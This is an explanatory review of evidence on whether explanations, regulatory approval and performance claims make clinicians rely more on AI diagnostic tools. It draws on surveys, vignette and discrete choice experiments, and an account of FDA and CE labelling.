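# Do explanations and regulatory approval make clinicians more willing to rely on AI diagnostic tools?

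## What it means to rely on a diagnostic tool, and how studies measure it

AI diagnostic tools take in medical data (a photograph of a mole, a chest X-ray, a set of blood results) and return a suggested diagnosis, a risk score or a marked spot on an image. A clinician (a physician or nurse) normally still makes the decision, so a tool that did well in testing helps a patient only if the clinician follows it when it is right. Developers, regulators and doctors' associations often assume that clinicians will rely on a tool more readily if it explains its suggestions, has official approval or comes with good test results. Surveys and experiments testing that assumption have had mixed results.

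Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is probably benign, but the tool puts the chance of melanoma at 83%. She can keep her view, move partway toward the tool's, or switch to it. Other information shown with the 83% may also influence her. An explanation is meant to show why the tool produced this particular output. A label can be a regulatory approval (permission to market the tool as a medical device, such as FDA clearance in the United States or a CE mark in Europe) or an endorsement by a professional society or hospital, which has no legal force. A performance claim describes how accurate the tool is, for example that it caught 90% of the melanomas in a test set.

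Explanations, approvals and performance claims could each help a clinician in a different way. An explanation lets her compare the tool's grounds with what she can see for herself. An approval or endorsement substitutes for checks she lacks the time and data to make, and a performance claim gives the tool's overall accuracy. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, point out that a person needs cues that vary from case to case to decide when to follow advice and when to override it. An explanation varies from mole to mole, but an approval or endorsement is the same for all of them, and a performance claim varies only if it is broken down by type of patient.

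Philosophers disagree about whether doctors should want explanations at all, a dispute Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) describe in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*. Alex London argues that medicine often works well using tested associations whose mechanisms nobody knows, so accuracy should come first, and demanding explanations may delay useful tools. Christian Herzog, and later Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, reply that accuracy is not enough for trust, which also requires justification and accountability. Mattioli and Pelillo lean towards the second view, but warn that an explanation that sounds plausible but misdescribes the model can produce misplaced confidence. These arguments address what should earn a doctor's trust, but finding out what changes doctors' decisions requires empirical evidence, and the answer depends on what a study measures.

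### Trust and reliance

Stated trust is what a clinician reports about a tool on a rating scale, including any intention to use it. Observed reliance is how far her decision moves towards, or agrees with, the tool's advice. The two can differ. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they feel about it. A clinician who trusts a tool may still not use it because she is already sure of her answer.

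How much people say they trust or rely on a tool is only loosely related to how much they actually rely on it, so a questionnaire would be a poor substitute for observing what they do. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on 223 dermatologists in Germany, run between June and September 2023. The doctors classified skin lesions with AI advice and then rated their agreement with statements such as "I believe in the system." Their ratings predicted their reliance, but explained only 5.8% of the variation in it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger link, with a correlation of 0.425 between stated and actual reliance, equivalent to about 18% of the variation.

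Much of the health literature rests on questionnaires. Of the 57 studies in the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 reported a rise in trust, confidence or willingness to use a system, and 11 reported a favourable change in clinicians' behaviour. Behaviour may have changed in the remaining studies too, since a study that did not record behaviour could not report a change in it.

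Whether observed reliance is good depends on whether the tool's advice is correct. Overreliance means following incorrect advice. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, give the example of a doctor who accepts a mistaken AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, resulting in potentially preventable deaths. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

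These definitions classify a decision by whether the advice was correct, not by how careful the doctor was. A doctor who follows wrong advice overrelies on it, whether they had no way to spot the error or never checked. The terms therefore don't by themselves imply blame.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of observed reliance is the share of final decisions that match the advice, but a doctor and a tool will often agree anyway. Most experiments therefore ask participants to answer alone, then show them the advice and let them revise, so that researchers can count how often people switch. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments it reviewed. This research seldom focuses on clinicians. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third simulated the AI.

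Switching is all or nothing. Where the answer is a number, such as a dose or a probability, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor's first estimate is 2, the tool advises 4, and she settles on 3, the weight of advice is (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway towards the advice. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 1 that she adopted it, and a negative value that she moved away from it. The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and unstable when the two are close. Küper and colleagues capped it at −1 and 1 to limit extreme values.

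The results from their dermatologists show how much the choice of measure matters. Each doctor rated 24 images on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", then saw simulated advice. The researchers had described the advice as 80% accurate and set it to be wrong on 5 of the 24 images. In 2,986 of the 5,352 decisions, the advice was right and the doctor ended up right too. But in 2,847 of those, the doctor had been right before seeing the advice, so counting agreement as reliance can overstate how much doctors relied on it.

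The informative cases are those where the doctor and the tool initially disagreed. When the doctor was wrong and the tool was right, she changed to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When she was right and the tool was wrong, she kept her answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). These dermatologists seldom followed bad advice, largely because they seldom followed any advice, and their average weight of advice was only about 0.1. Küper and colleagues counted any answer near the middle of the slider as wrong, so the 10% leaves out doctors who moved from a confident mistake to real doubt, which might have been enough to prompt a biopsy in a clinic.

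All these measures assume a single piece of advice that is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A doctor may exchange several messages with one, accept its second point, reject its third and use its wording in her final note. Researchers then have no clear first estimate from her, and no single point at which to measure how far her judgment shifted.

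### Why more reliance is not the same as better judgement

In this example, an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without an explanation, the doctor accepts 70% of its advice. With one, she accepts 80%, whether or not the AI is right. The last row of the table adds a hypothetical explanation that does help her tell good advice from bad.

| | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted |
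|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Explanation that raises acceptance across the board | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Explanation that helps her discriminate | 72 | 8 | 80 |

In the second row, the doctor relies on the tool more. Underreliance falls from 24 cases to 16 and overreliance rises from 14 to 16, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad, because she accepts both at the same rate. If an experiment reported only total acceptance, readers could not tell the second row from the third.

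Accuracy can also mislead. If the question is yes or no, so that rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, she gets 62 cases right without the explanation (56 + 6) and 68 with it (64 + 4). The whole gain comes from her following the AI more often when it is usually right, not from better judgement. If she followed it at the same rates but it were right in only 40 of 100 cases, the explanation would lower her score from 46 to 44.

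If the tool is more accurate than the doctor, patients benefit when she follows it more often, whatever her reason. This is roughly the argument for approval labels and performance claims, and it is reasonable. But a doctor who accepted all of the tool's answers would get only 80 cases right, the same as the tool. She can do better only by rejecting its answers in the right cases, as the doctor in the third row does to get 84.

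*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally defines reliance, separating the probability that a person follows a recommendation from her ability to tell one situation from another, and calculates the loss due to each. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made their decisions more accurate by making them follow the advice more often in general, with no sign that they had become better at catching its errors. Judging used-car prices is very different from practicing medicine, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) interprets earlier research on clinicians as showing a similar pattern, in which almost every type of explanation changes the weight they give to AI advice without necessarily helping them separate correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

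### The main kinds of explanation

The word "explanation" covers displays that look very different on screen. One kind, feature attribution, gives each input a score for how much it raised or lowered the model's output. In SHAP, a common method, inputs that raised the predicted probability get positive values and those that lowered it get negative ones. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) used a related method on a model that predicts which ward patients will soon die or need intensive care. In one example, the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving about 26 hours after admission raised the predicted risk far more than the average input did. A nurse can read that at a glance, but can also object that the oxygen reflects a colleague's earlier worry and is not a cause of the patient's risk.

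For scans and photographs, the equivalent is a heat map or saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that mattered most to the output. *A pipeline for developing deep learning prognostic prediction models* calls this the most common form of explanation in medical imaging. The map shows which parts mattered but not why, so the reader has to infer the reason. It can highlight the correct shadow in a lung even when the diagnosis of that shadow is wrong.

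Some tools instead show similar cases, such as earlier images with a known diagnosis, and the doctor makes the comparison herself. A related kind of explanation, the counterfactual, shows a version of the same patient altered just enough to change the tool's output. In the study by Brown and colleagues, one patient would have dropped out of the top 5% of risk with a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less oxygen and higher blood pressure. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* classes counterfactuals as example-based explanations, while Brown and colleagues treat them as a separate type.

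Written reasons are sentences that justify the output, and language models now produce them easily. They read like a colleague's note, which makes them both appealing and worrying. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, a model was instructed to explain its predicted verdict using the evidence it had been given. Such an explanation can be sensible and still leave out whatever drove the prediction. *Authors' Reply* (Bae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a critic's point that when a medical system adapts its tone to the doctor's emotions, accurate advice may become easier to take in and inaccurate advice harder to reject.

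Results may depend on the kind of explanation. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attribution methods, which include heat maps, tended to improve clinicians' opinions of a tool, but their effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear. Several studies of example-based explanations found improvements in both opinions and decisions. The reviewers call this evidence "methodologically fragile" and rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

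### What vignette experiments can and cannot show

Many of the experiments on clinicians are vignette experiments, in which researchers write a short clinical case, randomly vary some of its details and compare the responses. (In a related method, the discrete choice experiment, people choose between described options.) *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned vignette experiment with 420 American family doctors and internists. Each doctor reads about a patient and an AI tool, with the clinical risk (higher or lower), the length of the AI's description (long or short) and the certainty of its output (higher or lower) assigned at random. These details are randomized one at a time, with questions after each, whereas most vignette studies assign all the details at the start.

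Vignette studies randomly assign participants to read different versions of a case, so a difference between the groups can be attributed to the detail that varied. Hospital databases don't allow this inference, because doctors who encounter approved tools at work probably differ in many other ways from those who encounter unapproved ones. Vignettes are also inexpensive, present every participant with the same patient, and let researchers test a label or an explanation before anyone installs the tool.

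Vignettes involve no real patient, no liability if the answer is wrong and usually little time pressure. Bianchini, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Surveys in clinical research*, add that a vignette is static and tidied up, and they warn researchers against treating what respondents report as observed behaviour. Older evidence supports this warning. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* reports that doctors do less with real patients than they say they would in a hypothetical case, so vignettes measure clinicians' knowledge better than their behaviour. *How do clinicians rate patient's performance status using the ECOG performance scale?* suggests that some decisions are more extreme in vignettes than in real life because the emotions of dealing with a person are absent.

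It is hard to guess whether studies using written cases overstate or understate how much doctors rely on AI advice. A doctor with no patients waiting has time to read an explanation that she would skip in clinic, which would exaggerate its effect. She also can't be sued over a written case, which could make her more willing to follow the tool or more willing to ignore it. The difference between groups is probably more reliable than the acceptance rate in either one. If a label raises acceptance by ten percentage points in a study of written cases, it may well raise it by some amount in practice, but the study's acceptance rate is not a forecast of the rate in clinic.

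Some vignette studies record a clinician's diagnosis or choice of dose before and after the AI's advice, which measures observed reliance, though only with a written patient. Others measure stated trust, as in the plan by Kim and colleagues, where the main outcomes are five-point ratings of confidence in the AI and of its effectiveness. Kim and colleagues planned to invite a pool of 10,000 physicians, and three months of emailing in 2023 brought in 35 complete responses. Doctors who finish a long survey about AI for a $10 gift card may view AI somewhat differently from their colleagues.

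## What clinicians say they want from an AI tool, in surveys and choice experiments

For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association (AMA) asked 1,692 physicians what would persuade them to use an AI tool. ("Augmented intelligence" is the AMA's name for AI.) The survey ran from 15 January to 2 February 2026. The respondents came from a range of specialties and practice types and had a median of 20 years in practice. The answers are self-reported, so the survey measures stated trust, not reliance.

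### Validation, privacy and liability in the AMA survey

The AMA asked doctors to rate how important 21 attributes were "in facilitating the adoption of tools using AI into your practice", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). Of the 1,490 who answered, 88% gave a 4 or 5 to "Its safety and efficacy is validated by a trusted entity and monitored over time", and 86% did so for a guarantee of data privacy from both their own practice or hospital and their records supplier. A channel for reporting problems, cover under ordinary malpractice insurance and integration with the electronic health record also ranked near the top.

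Respondents rated recommendations much lower. Only 48% gave a 4 or 5 to a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty, and 44% to other doctors they knew using the tool. These were the only two of the 21 attributes that fewer than half rated important.

The survey's wording doesn't show that endorsements matter little to doctors or that official approval matters a lot. A "trusted entity" could be a regulator, a professional society, a university hospital or a testing laboratory, and a doctor who chose 5 could have had any of them in mind. The statement also combines validation before release with monitoring afterwards, so a doctor who cared about only one had to rate both together. Doctors may also underestimate how much their colleagues influence them. Their hospital's backing did affect how much they worried about patient privacy. With tools their institution had not provided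 or sponsored, 71% were somewhat or very concerned about it, against 42% with institutional tools.

In a separate question, the AMA asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each "would increase trust in AI and the likelihood that you adopt AI tools", and 1,419 answered. Clear liability rules had the best average rank, 3.0, and 31% of doctors ranked them first. Monitoring after release, including reports of adverse events and technical audits, averaged 3.4, and more oversight of AI-enabled medical devices by bodies such as the FDA averaged 3.6. Rules on patient consent and on telling patients about AI came last, at 4.7 and 4.8. Random ranking would give every action an average of 4.0, so doctors did prefer some actions to others, but fairly mildly.

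The AMA worded its ranking question as if all seven actions would increase trust, so a doctor who thought more FDA oversight would make no difference to her could only rank it low. The question was also about oversight in general. The AMA did not ask whether doctors prefer a tool with FDA clearance to an otherwise identical one without it, which is what a developer deciding whether to seek clearance wants to know.

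The AMA asked 422 doctors what they look for when deciding whether to use a tool, and let them pick two answers. Peer-reviewed literature was chosen by 50% and American clinical trials by 40%, while 24% wanted to know how physicians had been involved in developing the tool. The AMA published ratings for only four of its 21 attributes, and none of the four concerns whether a tool explains its outputs.

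Doctors' opinions of AI have slowly improved since the earlier waves, which surveyed 1,081 doctors in 2023 and 1,183 in 2024. The share who saw an advantage for patient care rose from 65% in 2023 to 69% in 2024 and 76% in 2026. The share who felt more excited than concerned rose from 30% to 35% to 37% over the same period, and in 2026 another 40% were equally excited and concerned. The 2026 report includes no earlier figures for the 21 attributes, so it doesn't show whether doctors have become more or less demanding about validation as they have used AI more.

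### How many doctors already use AI

Accounts of the AMA survey put the share of doctors who use AI at either 72% or 81%, and both figures come from the same question. The AMA showed doctors a list of 17 uses and asked which ones they had incorporated into their practice. In the 2026 survey, 72% named at least one. The 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered. The AMA labels this larger figure "any awareness or use" in one place and current use in another.

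The AMA describes the 81% as double the 2023 figure of 38%, but the 2023 survey did not offer "unsure" as an answer. Counting only doctors who named a use gives 38% in 2023, 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, so most of the growth came after 2024, later than some reports suggested. Healthcare Purchasing News' *AMA Shares Results of Survey Regarding Physician Use of AI* (2026) said adoption had "soared" from 38% to 66% between 2023 and 2024, but 18 of those 66 percentage points were doctors who were unsure. The recalculated figures are still only roughly comparable, because in 2026 the AMA lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 and began counting some people who had not finished the survey.

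TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives the right usage rate, 72%, but puts the AMA's sample at 2,051 doctors, a number that does not appear in the AMA's report. The higher number might include people whose responses were too incomplete to count, but neither organisation explains the difference, so 1,692 is the safer figure. TechTarget's figures of 70% for privacy and 66% for validation include only the doctors who chose "very important", not those who chose 4.

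Diagnosis accounts for only a small part of this use. In 2026, 17% of the AMA's respondents used AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, while 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care. A differently worded question can give a much higher figure. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 American clinicians, 89% of whom had used AI for work in the past year. Among primary care doctors, 53% had used it to review test results or imaging, which some of them might not call diagnosis. Thompson reports clinicians' answers about use, training and patients' comfort with AI, but none about what would persuade a reluctant doctor.

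### Who doctors want to oversee the tools

*Doctors distrust tech companies to regulate clinical AI* (Yesil, October 2026) reports on a survey of 335 health professionals about large language models, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. About 65% wanted professional medical associations to regulate these tools, while 29% trusted technology companies to do it, and two thirds had no confidence at all in existing oversight. The respondents came from a mailing list on health innovation and 78% worked in the northeastern United States, so they may differ a good deal from other clinicians. Yesil suspects they know more about technology than the average doctor, in which case unfamiliarity alone wouldn't explain their distrust.

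This doesn't show that a medical association's endorsement would make doctors use a tool, because wanting an association to write the rules is different from following its recommendations. Fewer than half of the AMA's respondents said that a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty mattered much to them. The two samples differ, though, so neither result refutes the other.

A hospital's own approval may be more visible to clinicians than evidence that an AI tool works. Wolters Kluwer, which sells information and software to hospitals, surveyed doctors and nurses about AI policies at work. Its *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 51% of those aware of such policies knew of a list of approved and unapproved tools, but only 35% knew of any guidelines for checking whether a tool's output was accurate. Its *Defining AI's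 role in the care setting remains a key challenge* reports that respondents most often named the cost of implementation as what was holding AI back in their organisations, followed by doubts about quality and reliability and a lack of trustworthy data.

Doctors also say they want explanations. *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility* (Hendrix, 2020) cites a New Zealand survey in which 88% of physicians said they would be more likely to trust an algorithm that gave an understandable explanation of its decisions. This result is unsurprising, since few doctors are likely to say that such an explanation would make them trust an algorithm less.

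### From ratings to choices

A doctor answering rating questions can call privacy, validation, insurance cover and every other item on the list very important, and majorities of the AMA's respondents did call 19 of the 21 attributes important. When the AMA instead limited them to two answers on what would help most in evaluating or implementing a tool, 33% chose clinical evidence, 25% chose a step-by-step guide to implementation, and only 11% chose a marketplace of vetted products. This was a different question from the one about validation, but the answers suggest that doctors can rate something highly and still give it low priority.

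In a discrete choice experiment, researchers describe two or more imaginary tools using the same few attributes, such as accuracy and price, and ask doctors which one they would choose. Doctors have to set priorities, because the more accurate tool may cost more or give reasoning that nobody can follow. Each doctor makes a series of these choices with the details changed, and the researchers use the choices to estimate how much each attribute mattered.

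The usual starting point is the conditional logit model. It gives each option j a value V_j, which is the sum of the weights of its features, and converts those values into probabilities:

P(j) = exp(V_j) / sum of exp(V_k)

The sum in the denominator covers every option, including "none of these" if the researchers allowed it. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the options' values. Two options with equal values are equally likely to be chosen, and an option whose value is about 0.7 higher than another's is twice as likely to be chosen. The weights have no natural unit, so a weight of 0.4 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the other weights in the same experiment.

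*Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022) reports an experiment with German radiologists. Suppose a start-up offers two tools that mark lesions on scans, each at €3 per study. Tool A makes diagnosis 50% faster but finds only what the radiologist would have found. Tool B makes diagnosis only 10% faster but finds abnormalities the radiologist would have missed.

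The shared features contribute 0.298 for the application, 0.120 for the start-up and 3 × −0.161 for the price, or about −0.064 in total. Tool A gains 0.395 for speed and loses 0.242 for quality. Tool B loses 0.434 for speed and gains 0.242 for quality. Choosing neither has a value of −1.450.

| | Tool A (faster) | Tool B (finds more) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, V | 0.089 | −0.256 | −1.450 |
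| exp(V) | 1.093 | 0.775 | 0.235 |
| Probability of choice | 52% | 37% | 11% |

By this estimate, radiologists would choose the faster tool more often than the one that catches what they miss.

### German radiologists choosing an assistance tool

Von Wedel and Hagist recruited radiologists through the mailing lists of Germany's two main radiology associations between September 2020 and March 2021, and analysed answers from 114. Their average age was 51, about three quarters worked outside hospitals, and 46% already used some AI tool. Each made ten choices, picking one of two tools or neither.

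To compare attributes, the researchers divided the gap between the weights of each attribute's best and worst levels by the total of all the gaps, excluding price. The last column of the table includes price, using their published weights and the gap between €3 and €9.

| Attribute | Levels | Relative weight, without price | Relative weight, with price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 10%, 30% or 50% | 38% | 26% |
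| Application | Marking lesions on CT and MRI; sorting screening mammograms; shortening MRI scans | 32% | 22% |
| Quality | Same as the radiologist or better | 22% | 15% |
| Provider | Scanner manufacturer; radiology software supplier; AI start-up | 8% | 6% |
| Price per study | €3, €6 or €9 | left out | 31% |

Von Wedel and Hagist conclude that saving time was the most important feature, ahead of quality, but price has the largest weight once it is included. The experiment never offered a tool that performed worse than a radiologist. The researchers had planned to include one but dropped it because the experts who tested the questions avoided every tool described that way. The radiologists were therefore choosing between good and better quality, and their answers do not show that they would accept more missed cancers to finish sooner.

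The headline adoption rate of 81% is also generous. It compares a tool with average features to no tool, but the formula leaves out price, so it treats the tool as free. At €6 per study, the same weights give 62%. Von Wedel and Hagist also calculated that radiologists would choose the least attractive tool in the experiment over no tool 25% of the time at €9 and 46% at €3.

The attributes did not include explanation, evidence or regulatory approval. The closest attribute to a label was the provider's identity, which had no statistically significant effect on the choices. Radiologists' trust in AI also had no significant effect on their preferences. But with only 114 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

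### American primary care clinicians choosing AI for breast screening

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Hendrix, Hauber and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier American experiment in which explanation and evidence were both attributes. Hendrix's dissertation describes the experiment in full. The participants were 91 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners, who often order mammograms and discuss them with patients. Each made 15 choices between two imaginary AI products, and could say each time that they preferred a radiologist working alone. Interviews with four clinicians helped the researchers choose the six attributes.

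The relative weights below follow from the coefficients in the dissertation, by the same method of comparing best and worst levels.

| Attribute | Worst level | Best level | Gap in weights | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Misses 15% of cancers | Misses 6% | 2.68 | 28% |
| Specificity | 15% of healthy women get a false alarm | 6% do | 1.68 | 18% |
| Understandable reasoning | Not understandable | Understandable by clinicians | 1.56 | 16% |
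| Supporting evidence | Observational data only | Randomised trial | 1.24 | 13% |
| Radiologist's role | Reviews no images | Reviews all images | 1.16 | 12% |
| Diversity of training data | Represents 50% of patients well | Represents 100% well | 1.16 | 12% |

Hendrix expected sensitivity and understandable reasoning to matter most. Sensitivity came first, but understandable reasoning ranked slightly below specificity. He concludes that clinicians value explanations but don't treat them as essential, because high accuracy or more diverse training data can make up for reasoning that nobody can understand.

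Still, the clinicians valued explanation surprisingly highly. Suppose one product misses 11% of cancers and gives reasoning that clinicians can understand, and another misses 6% and gives none they can follow, but the two are otherwise identical. The first scores 0.08 + 0.79 = 0.87 and the second 1.30 − 0.77 = 0.53, so a clinician with average preferences who had to choose one would pick the first about 58% of the time. The estimates are too imprecise to make much of the difference between 58% and 50%, but they suggest that these clinicians valued an understandable product about as highly as finding five more of every hundred cancers.

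Hendrix also grouped the clinicians by their priorities, since an average can hide disagreement. The largest group, about 45%, put sensitivity first by a wide margin, but their weights still imply that they would split almost evenly between the two products just described. About 24% cared most about having a radiologist confirm every image. For the remaining 31%, no attribute stood out. The journal article gives slightly different shares for the first and third groups.

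The clinicians much preferred a randomised trial to observational data, and the gap of 1.24 between them mattered about as much as cutting missed cancers from 11% to 6%. Adding observational data to a trial brought no further benefit. The experiment did not include FDA approval as an attribute. Approval could not have stood in for evidence because, as Hendrix notes, the FDA does not require trials for these products. In 1998 it approved an early computer-aided detection system for mammograms that later studies found ineffective in clinics.

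The exact weights should be interpreted cautiously. Only 22 of the 350 clinicians invited by post took part, and the other 69 participants came through referrals, which may have brought in people with similar views. Participants also never saw an explanation. They only read a statement that the product's reasoning was understandable, whereas a real heat map might be confusing or wrong. Finally, primary care clinicians order mammograms but do not interpret them, so they would rarely use an explanation to decide whether to believe the AI about a particular image.

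*Radiologist Preferences for Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support During Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2022), a follow-up, put similar questions to the doctors who do read the images. It describes two experiments, one on tools that detect cancer and one on tools that predict future risk, with eight choices for each. Allegretto reported in *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* that radiologists wanted a detection tool that balanced sensitivity and specificity, and that they wanted to see its markings only after finishing their own reading. Showing the markings late lets a radiologist form her own opinion before the AI can influence it, so this preference was partly about limiting their reliance on the tool.

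### What the choice experiments have left out

Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed all the English-language discrete choice experiments on health AI that they could find up to March 2026. The review covers 27 studies containing 28 experiments. Most surveyed the public or patients. Only seven studies surveyed health professionals, with 863 participants in total, 362 of them from a single study in Ghana.

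Across all groups, effectiveness was the most important attribute in 17 of 30 settings. In the eight experiments with professionals, it came first in four, all about breast cancer or radiotherapy. In the other four, the most important attribute was speed in one, the form in which the tool presents its information in another, and the way people interact with the tool in two. Explanation was an attribute in three of the eight and never came first. A few of the review's classifications look unreliable. For example, it lists interaction as the least important attribute for the German radiologists, but its own table shows no such attribute in that experiment.

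Another experiment helps explain the puzzling German result about time and quality. Lewandowska and colleagues (2025) asked 82 radiation oncology professionals in Australia about AI tools, and did include a tool that would make accuracy worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, these professionals valued keeping accuracy at its current level as worth 111 minutes of their time. This fits the idea that doctors will give up further gains in quality for speed once they consider the quality good enough, but will give up a lot of speed to stop quality getting worse.

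The results of a comparison like this also depend heavily on the range of options. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which diagnostic accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% and diagnosis took between 0 and 30 minutes. Accuracy had much more room to make a difference, but time would probably have seemed far more important if the longest wait had been a week. The 16% for understandable reasoning in the American experiment therefore depends on the extremes Hendrix chose, and would have been smaller if the worst product had missed half of all cancers.

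Researchers also disagree about how well these choices predict behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which choice experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of choices. Hendrix says his results cannot be used to forecast how many clinics would adopt the products, because patients, insurers and radiologists also influence adoption. Choosing a tool is also different from following its advice, and the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study seldom followed AI advice.

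Regulatory approval is the largest gap in this evidence. Zhang and colleagues sorted 163 attributes into categories, and only four fell under governance, where approval would most naturally belong. Only one of those four comes from an experiment with clinicians, in which 109 Dutch trauma surgeons chose between mobile apps. Governance ranked first in one experiment, in which 340 American patients chose between smartwatch and smartphone tools for detecting an irregular heartbeat.

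## Regulatory approval and professional endorsement shown as labels

How much a regulatory approval should reassure a doctor depends on what the authority checked, which varies a good deal between labels.

### What clearance, approval and a CE mark certify

People often call any device that the FDA allows on the market "FDA approved", but strictly speaking most AI tools are only cleared.

| Label | What it means | Clinical evidence behind it |
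|---|---|---|
| FDA approval | The FDA judged a high-risk device to be safe and effective | Usually clinical studies |
| FDA clearance, or 510(k) | The FDA judged the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market | Often none beyond tests of performance |
| FDA De Novo classification | The FDA accepted a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device with no earlier equivalent | Varies, but often includes clinical data |
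| CE mark | The manufacturer declares that the device meets European rules, and an outside body checks all but the lowest-risk devices | A clinical evaluation, which can draw on existing data |

Hekler and Buettner (2026) report in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* that about 96.7% of AI devices on the American market got there through 510(k) clearance. A cleared tool may be excellent, but clearance mainly shows that it resembles an older product, not that patients do better when doctors use it.

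Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues of 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA, which found randomised trials for only 22 of them (4%). It counted 148 devices with prospective validation, on patients followed from the start of the study, and 144 with retrospective validation, on existing data. At least 207 devices (40%) were in none of these groups. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of authorised AI devices at more than 1,000, so the share with trials may have changed.

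A CE mark can require even less evidence. According to Hekler and Buettner, Google's tool for identifying skin lesions has a CE mark in the lowest risk class, supported only by retrospective studies. The EU AI Act will require the instructions for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic AI, to state the system's accuracy, its known risks and its performance for specific groups of patients. However, the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

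An official label also doesn't guarantee an explanation. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA called transparency and explainability "important factors" without requiring them. LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease, gives its result without an explanation.

### Software that needs no FDA review

Some decision support software can legally reach American clinicians without any FDA label because Congress excluded it from the definition of a medical device in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The guidance was issued in January and replaced a 2022 version.

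Software must meet four conditions to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must work from ordinary medical information, such as patient records and clinical references, and it must support a clinician's decision without determining it. Clinicians must also be able to review and understand its recommendations independently, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* explains.

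Software that reads X-rays, mammograms or photographs of moles remains a medical device, however well it explains its results, because the exclusion doesn't cover programs that analyse images. A program that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, medications and history could qualify, but programs aimed at patients or their carers generally don't.

The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA will now choose not to enforce the device rules ("enforcement discretion") when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that developers should still expect oversight if their software issues time-critical directives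 or obscures its logic.

Under American law, this kind of software doesn't need FDA review if it explains its reasoning well enough for a clinician to check. This is sensible if clinicians do check, and if the explanation accurately describes how the software reached its advice. It also means that one product may have an FDA label while another has a checkable explanation, so comparing the two would not show which feature a doctor was responding to.

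### The missing experiment on clinicians

Isolating the effect of approval would be fairly simple. Researchers would show every clinician the same tool, with the same accuracy and advice, and tell a random half that the FDA had cleared it. A search found no such experiment with physicians or nurses, but the search was short, particularly on nurses, so one may exist.

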